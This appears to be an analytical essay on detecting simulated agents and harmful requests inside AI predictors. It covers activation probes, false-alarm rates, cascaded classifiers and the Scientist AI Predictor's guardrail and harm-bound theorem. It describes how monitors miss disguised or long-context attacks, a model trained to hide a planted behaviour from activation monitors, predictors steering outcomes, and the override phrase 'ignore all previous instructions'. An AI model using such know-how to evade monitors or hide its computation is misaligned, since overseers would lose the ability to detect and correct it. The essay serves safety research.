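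Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, made this kind of comparison for harmful requests, using 15 language models and reworded prompts. On every model, a classifier based on word frequencies ranked harmful requests better than a published activation monitor called Latent Guard. Reading activations just before the reply worked better, catching 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals at the same false alarm rate. But these readings largely followed each model's decision to refuse, so they can't catch a harmful request that the model is fully willing to answer.

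A check for detailed agents would benefit from following the model's own computation, because the auditor needs to know what the model does with a query. Mishra and colleagues test for this using prompts that one model refuses and another answers. A score based only on a prompt's wording would be the same for both models, so it couldn't match both outcomes. An auditor could adapt the test by looking for queries on which only one of two world models simulates the negotiator.

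### How far current detectors are from these numbers

The detector in the table has an AUROC above 0.9999. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, 7.6% of its alarms are real when 2% of cases are attacks, and 0.4% are real when 0.1% are attacks. At the example predictor's rate of 1 in 100,000, it would raise about 25,000 false alarms for each real one. The share of real alarms also depends on which ordinary cases the test includes. At the 2% rate, it was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were clearly harmless and 3.9% when they all resembled attacks. For the example predictor, the ordinary cases that resemble agents would be unusual offers that the model answers from a stored threshold.

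A monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm, because AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would use. One monitor that Gao tested had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether an AI agent would follow an attacker's instructions. At a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%, it caught none of 38 such cases. Two other monitors had thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10%, but their false-alarm rates on new cases were about 19% and 20%.

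False alarms also add up over a conversation. If each turn has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about 5% of ordinary 50-turn conversations will contain at least one.

Setting a very strict threshold is also difficult because it takes a large sample of ordinary queries, which may accidentally include trigger queries. Under the formula Gao uses, a developer needs about 300,000 independent ordinary queries to guarantee a false alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. A random sample of that size from the example predictor's traffic would contain about three trigger queries. If the developer mistook them for ordinary queries and set the threshold at the highest score in the sample, the threshold would probably be high enough to miss many agents.

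A second check can remove many false alarms. Kramár and colleagues pass a probe's uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the combination makes fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a probe to screen every exchange with Anthropic's Claude for dangerous weapons information and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger check. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic and cost about 40 times less than an earlier version that used the stronger kind of check on every exchange. At the same rate, checks on the example predictor would still flag 5,000 queries a day, compared with 100 trigger queries.

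If a second check kept 99% of the real alarms in the worked example and 1% of the false ones, about 98 real and 100 false alarms would remain. But the second check may well misclassify the same queries as the first, and the agent that the first check missed never reaches the second.

### Agents unlike the training examples

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes that probes are almost always trained on synthetic examples. A developer would probably train a probe to detect detailed agents on short invented deals, then use it on real deals with years of emails.

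In tests on Gemini, a plain linear probe missed 14% of short requests for help with cyberattacks but 99% of those placed in very long prompts, because averaging over hundreds of thousands of tokens diluted the signal from the few relevant ones. Kramár and colleagues instead selected a probe that takes the highest score among short stretches of text. It missed 9% of the short requests and 3% of the long ones, without any training on long prompts. But it missed 42% when another AI rewrote the requests to disguise them.

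Better design can solve a problem the developer knows about. The developer can also retrain the probe on each confirmed agent, and use anomaly detection for kinds of agent nobody has seen. But training the world model to raise fewer alarms would be a mistake, because the model might learn to hide the signal. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested a model trained to make its planted behaviour look normal in its activations. A standard distance measure reached an AUROC of only 0.66 on it, though their own method still ranked every case correctly.

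Checking queries also has theoretical limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models accept harmful prompts that a filter can't distinguish from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internals. A probe has that access, so the result doesn't rule out a good probe.

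### Counting the agents it missed

Developers also have the least evidence about how well the detector works on rare queries. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1% of agents, a developer needs it to catch about 300 independent, confirmed agents without a miss. The example predictor instantiates that many in three days, but the developer sees only the ones the detector flags. To find the missed agents, the developer would have to search the unflagged queries, of which about one in 10 million contains one.

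A second detector can help estimate the total number of agents if its misses are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the first catches 90 agents in a day, the second catches 80, and 72 are on both lists. The first caught 72 of the second's 80, or 90%, which suggests that its 90 catches are 90% of a total of 100. If both detectors tend to miss the same agents, this method underestimates the total.

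That is a real danger for detectors that use the same evidence. Johnston and colleagues compared how well different methods performed across tasks and layers. The performance of two methods that both measured how unusual the activations were had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was only 0.60 between one of these methods and a method that estimated how changes inside the network would affect the answer. The second detector should therefore use something other than the activations themselves, even if it is less accurate on its own.

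### Stopping after the agent has run

A check that withholds the answer in time can address the concern that a simulated strategist will influence the buyer. It does less to address the concern that a simulated person might have moral standing, because the simulation has already run, at least in part. Under the working definition, there is no detailed agent to detect until the model starts comparing the negotiator's options. When Schirmer and colleagues tested their stopping rule on maths problems, it typically flagged wrong solutions about halfway through.

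Confirming an alarm can make this worse, because running the query again with different payoffs may simulate the negotiator a second time. The method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues runs the model many times on each query.

A developer could move the check earlier by using a probe that predicts, from the model's reading of the query, whether the model is about to simulate someone. The system could then give the coarse answer immediately, with a limit on computation per query as a backstop. Such a probe would probably raise more false alarms, since that early it has little evidence beyond the query's topic and wording. It could also come too late for a small agent like the negotiator, whose choice takes only a few multiplications, because the model might finish them while still reading the question.

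## A worked case: the safety argument for the Scientist AI Predictor

The proposed Scientist AI Predictor includes a check that runs on every query and estimates whether the answer would lead to harm before the system releases it. The check doesn't look for detailed agents. Bengio and colleagues combine it with a theorem that bounds harm across the range of Predictors that training might produce. The theorem is a useful test case because a reader could easily mistake its bound on harm for a guarantee that the Predictor never simulates a strategist.

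### How the Predictor works

Before training, a program sorts the raw data into two kinds of record. It records measurements, the results of executed code and proven statements as facts. It records everything else as communication acts, which state who said what, where and when. For example, one record might state that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. If the negotiator emails that a rival has made a bid, the record states only that she wrote this, and the Predictor has to estimate whether it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that these labels remove the incentive to imitate the goal-directed or deceptive people who wrote much of the text. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the sorting program but don't yet have a finished algorithm.

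Training pushes the Predictor towards a fixed target, the Bayesian posterior. The posterior consists of the probabilities that follow from the data and the prior, a set of starting assumptions. The training loss is zero only if the Predictor matches the posterior on every query.

Bengio and colleagues require that nothing in the Predictor's training depend on what its answers cause in the world, a rule they call consequence-invariance. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. A predictor could similarly learn to make its published forecasts come true if developers scored it on how they turned out. Under the rule, developers may add those outcomes to the data for a later training run, but they can't use them to adjust the current Predictor or to choose between versions of it.

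The formal version of the rule uses symmetry. If possible futures that the prior treats as equally likely are swapped, such as heads and tails for every future coin toss, training must treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In one example, a counter moves left or right at each step, and the published forecast shifts the odds. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the counter to +5 from both sides, because any pull it exerts must have a mirror image. It can still steer the counter to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry doesn't rule out all steering.

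The Predictor has a fast mode, in which it answers directly, and a slower mode, in which it averages over hidden causes that the Explainer, a second trained model, proposes. Suppose the query is whether the negotiator will sign, and the Explainer proposes "She thinks the buyer is probably desperate". If the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.75, and gives her signing a probability of 0.1 if it is true and 0.9 if it is false, the answer is

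0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3

If her emails raise the 0.75 to 0.95, the answer falls to 0.14.

The slower mode is designed for refinement on demand. The Explainer might propose statements about what the negotiator believes, what she wants and what each option is worth to her. If the Predictor used all of these to predict her choice, the linked calls would meet the working definition of a detailed agent. Bengio and colleagues don't make this comparison.

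Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail queries the Predictor twice more, for the probability of a designated harmful event if the system releases the answer and for the probability if it withholds the answer. The guardrail compares the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and if releasing the answer would raise them by at least a set amount, the system returns "noprediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance of success and a 30% chance that releasing this figure causes harm, so the system withholds it. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7.

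The guardrail's queries are often about people too. To estimate what the buyer would do with a forecast of 0.14, the Predictor may have to work through the buyer's choices as well as the negotiator's. With two harm queries for each user query, the example predictor would answer another 20 million queries a day. If triggers were as common among these as among other queries, they would produce another 200 detailed agents a day. So this guardrail may well reduce harm while making the claim "this model contains no detailed agents" harder to support.

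No one can test the argument on a finished system yet. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, describes the AI as something researchers in Montreal are still building.

### The theorem, term by term

The theorem states that, at every training step,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

"Dangerous" has a technical meaning here. The designers choose a harmful event H, such as the system making it harder for people to shut it down, and a limit, A_safe. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. For example, if H has a one in a million chance when the system never answers, and A_safe is 1, a Predictor is dangerous if using it would raise that chance above about 2.7 in a million.

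The ideal posterior supplies these probabilities. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, a Predictor that overlooks it doesn't count as dangerous. The theorem doesn't settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a separate question.

The definitions of the two terms on the right group all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, such as 0.30 to 0.31. Before training, the weights are random, and some share of the Predictors in each band is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these shares. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a band.

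For example, suppose R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000. After training, at most one in a million of the Predictors in each band is dangerous, so at most one in a million is dangerous overall. Training is supposed to move Predictors into bands with lower loss, but this doesn't affect the overall bound because the same bound holds in every band. The proof is this calculation summed over the bands.

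It is hard to show that the product is small. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, but if it were a billion in this example, the bound would be 1 and rule out nothing. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither term can be computed directly in practice, so the theorem doesn't yet give a numerical bound for any real system.

The bound also applies to each training step separately. If a developer saves 100 versions during training and picks one by its scores, the chance that the chosen version is dangerous could be up to 100 times the bound.

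Bengio and colleagues don't start from an existing language model. A developer who started from one to save money would need a new argument that R_shell is small, because every starting Predictor might share goal-directed behavior that the language model had learned from human text.

### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

The main argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Predictor that serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harmful event is severe harm to a number of users who were healthy at first. For the chatbot to cause it gradually, the Predictor has to judge many harmful replies safe. With 100 such replies to each of 100 users, that makes 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in 100 would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that would make them all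 is

0.01^10,000 = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

Bengio and colleagues stress that the figure of one in 100 is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is the actual share of Predictors that would make the whole set of errors, whatever its value. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) makes a similar calculation for the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good and a win takes about 100 good moves, a player who moves at random has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of winning.

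The 2026 paper also has a version of the argument that replaces the independence assumption with a geometric one. It treats a Predictor's errors as a vector in a space with roughly one dimension for each possible query. Suppose there are a million dimensions, and 10,000 of them matter for H. On average, a vector pointing in a random direction has 1% of its squared length in those 10,000 dimensions. If a Predictor is dangerous only when they contain at least 2% of the squared length, the paper's formula implies that the fraction of Predictors that are dangerous is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

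This calculation assumes that arrows are equally likely to point in any direction. Bengio and colleagues warn that the result weakens if the errors that matter for H lie along "flat" directions, in which a Predictor can be very wrong with little increase in its loss. An ordinary Predictor in the band could then have far more than 1% of its error in those directions, and if 2% were typical, the formula would give no protection.

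### What the bound doesn't cover

The theorem allows the Predictor to simulate agents. Bengio and colleagues accept that the ideal posterior may contain models of malicious agents, and argue that this doesn't make the posterior itself a malicious agent. A Predictor that simulates 100 negotiators a day could be safe by their definition, while one that consistently underestimated harm could be dangerous even if it contained no detailed agents.

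| | The theorem | "This model contains no detailed agents" |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Use of the Predictor raises the log-odds of H by more than A_safe | The model instantiates a detailed agent |
| What it ranges over | Predictors that training might produce | Queries to one trained model |
| One harmless simulated negotiator | Consistent with the bound | Refutes the claim if it covers every query |

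The argument also does not cover honest but uncoordinated mistakes, deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, agents that developers build on top of the Predictor, or Predictors that interact with one another. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

LawZero expects some familiar attacks to become much less effective. If a user types "ignore all previous instructions", the system treats this only as something somebody wrote. But a user can also ask what a ruthless negotiator would do next. This question contains no instruction for the Predictor to disregard. Even if the text is labelled as something a user wrote, the Predictor still has to answer the question, and an accurate answer may require simulating an agent in detail.

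The argument holds only if the ideal posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail, which Bengio and colleagues say developers must check or assume for each harmful event. The guardrail evaluates one answer at a time, so even a Predictor that matched the posterior exactly could be dangerous if individually acceptable answers added up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose 10,000 answers each raise the log-odds of a harmful event H by 0.001, and these increases add together. The odds would then grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, raising a one-in-a-million probability to about 2%.

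Experiments could refute a claim that R_shell is small. Researchers could train many Predictors, search those with similar loss for dangerous ones, and reject the claim if they found too many. Bengio and colleagues point out that such searches alone can't certify that R_shell is small. If 100 trained Predictors were all safe, the 3/n rule would only bound the dangerous share after training at about 3%. R_shell itself is even harder to measure, because it concerns random networks at every level of loss, and random networks almost never predict well.

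### Errors too rare to affect the loss

Bengio and colleagues say that coordinated errors about harm incur high loss, and LawZero likewise argues that training directly penalises the miscalibration that harm would require. Refinement on demand casts doubt on this, because a model that simulates agents only on rare queries could answer those queries terribly with almost no effect on its average loss. The calculations that follow are not from the paper.

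Suppose a Predictor gives such answers to one query in a million, and each adds 5 nats to the loss. A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, and 5 nats is the extra penalty for giving an event that happens a probability about 148 times too low. The average loss rises by

5 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.000005

That is 2,000 times smaller than the 0.01 gap that remained when researchers split a small language model into parts. At the example predictor's volume, a difference that small would mean ten terrible answers a day from a Predictor with almost the same loss as one that gave none.

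The theorem still holds, because it compares Predictors within a band and doesn't assume that the loss distinguishes the dangerous ones. But errors like these lie along very flat directions, which weakens the geometric argument for a small R_shell.

Bengio and colleagues partly address this by requiring that safety queries, including those the guardrail uses, make up at least a set share of the weight in the training loss. If that share is 10%, an error of 5 nats on every safety query adds 0.5 to the loss, which a developer would surely notice. But there are a great many safety queries, since they include every query whose answer could change the probability of H. If the errors took up only a millionth of the weight on safety queries, they would add

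0.1 × 5 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.0000005

To add even 0.01, they would have to take up 2% of that weight.

The requirement is therefore a good safeguard against a Predictor that underestimates harm in general, but it helps much less if the Predictor goes wrong only when a particular kind of agent is involved. A developer could give extra weight to unusual strategic situations, where detailed agents are most likely, but would still have to think of the right situations before training.

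### One agent behind many errors

The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ also depends on the errors having separate causes, and a simulated agent could be a common cause of thousands of them. Suppose the Predictor judges the chatbot's replies by working through the chatbot's aims and plans, and a flaw in the network makes it output what the chatbot would say about a reply's safety instead of whether the reply is safe. That one flaw could produce all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in a million has it, at least one in a million is dangerous, whether the harm requires ten errors or 10,000. This example also goes beyond the paper.

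Bengio and colleagues reply that lasting harm requires a structured pattern of errors, wherever the errors come from, and that such patterns are rare. They explicitly include errors from a goal-seeking process inside the network and from giving too much weight to a hidden malicious agent as an explanation of the data.

Such patterns are rare among all possible tables of answers. But a network uses the same weights to answer different queries, so some patterns will be far more common than others. The Sokoban network, for instance, uses the same small block of weights to extend routes at every square, so a flaw in that block could affect the whole board.

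The paper's formula accounts for this with a term called initialization distortion, which measures how much more common dangerous patterns are among randomly initialised networks than they would be under an even spread. In the example, the distortion would have to raise 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 10⁻⁶. Bengio and colleagues set the term to zero in the ideal case and don't estimate it for a real network. They note that initialization could instead make dangerous patterns rarer if the Predictor starts out giving probabilities near 0.5, because a dangerous underestimate has to be much lower than that.

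Training could also raise the dangerous share, even though it never rewards harm. It will tend to build machinery for simulating agents wherever this improves accuracy, and the flaw may be more common in networks that have such machinery. Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether, among Predictors with similar loss, gradients or other quantities that guide training can predict which ones are dangerous. If they can, C_bad may be large.

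Simulating an agent makes a Predictor dangerous only if the Predictor also has an additional flaw, and there is no known demonstration of such a flaw in a system like this. An accurate simulation of a manipulative chatbot would help the guardrail, because it would show where the conversation was heading. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that if the posterior contains a malicious agent, it also assigns a high probability to the harm that agent would do, so the guardrail becomes more cautious.

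### Memory and explanations

The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, which Bengio and colleagues count as a further defence. This hinders an agent whose strategy depends on remembering earlier queries. But the flaw in the chatbot example doesn't depend on memory, since the same weights would run the same faulty simulation whenever a similar query arrived. The surrounding software may also supply some memory, because in the paper's design, the context for a harm estimate can include a history of earlier queries.

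Another defence is that the Explainer's statements leave a written record. If a hidden strategist shaped an answer and the network can describe it, Bengio and colleagues expect auditors to find it in samples of the Explainer's statements. Training also penalises explanations whose stated probabilities don't support the conclusion. For a query about the negotiator, such statements would be much easier to interpret than a probe's score.

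These records don't exist until somebody runs the query, so they help much more with checks during use than with a static audit. The fast mode doesn't produce them. They could also cause many false alarms, because an honest explanation of what people will do should mention their beliefs and goals. An auditor would have to distinguish a strategist whose presence explains the data from one whose aims are distorting the answer.

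Bengio and colleagues concede that a network may hold information it can't express in words. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hard, Bengio said the statements might drift from their ordinary meaning, and he could not completely rule this out. If "she wants cash" came to stand for something else inside the network, an auditor could read the whole record and still misunderstand the computation.

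### The prior penalty for hidden agendas

The original 2025 proposal for Scientist AI also argues that the theories the system uses to explain its data are unlikely to contain hidden agendas. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, so ten bits of instructions for an agent would make the theory 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less likely a priori. Elaborate instructions would probably take many more bits, and 100 bits would reduce the prior by a factor of about 10³⁰. Pursuing the agenda would also use computation that the system needs for its predictions, so the theory would probably fit the data less well.

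This is a good argument against an agenda that doesn't improve predictions. If two theories predict the data equally well, and one also contains a plan to mislead users, the plan only adds length. The proposal doesn't apply the argument to accurate models of real people. The argument is much weaker there, because such a model can improve predictions enough to offset the penalty for its extra length. Suppose that including the negotiator's aims in a theory raises the probability it gives to each of her past decisions from 0.3 to 0.9. Each decision then triples the odds of the longer theory relative to the shorter one. After seven decisions, the odds have grown by a factor of 3⁷ = 2,187, which more than offsets the penalty for ten extra bits.

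A theory that describes no one in particular can also lead to a detailed simulation of an agent. It might contain only a general rule that people tend to choose what they expect will best serve their aims. When the buyer supplies the negotiator's emails and the terms of the offer, the system can use the rule to derive her choice. The prior penalises the rule's length once, however many people the system applies it to, and doesn't penalise the computation needed to apply it. The 2025 proposal gives the example of Go, whose rules fit on a page of code, although playing it well takes a large neural network. A short theory of human choice could similarly require long computations about individual people.

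Limited computing power does make simulation less likely, because it favours theories that take little computation to apply. But under the refinement rule, it only discourages detail that isn't worth the extra computation. The detail was worth it for the negotiator's unusual offer, so there would still be reason for a well-trained Predictor to simulate her.
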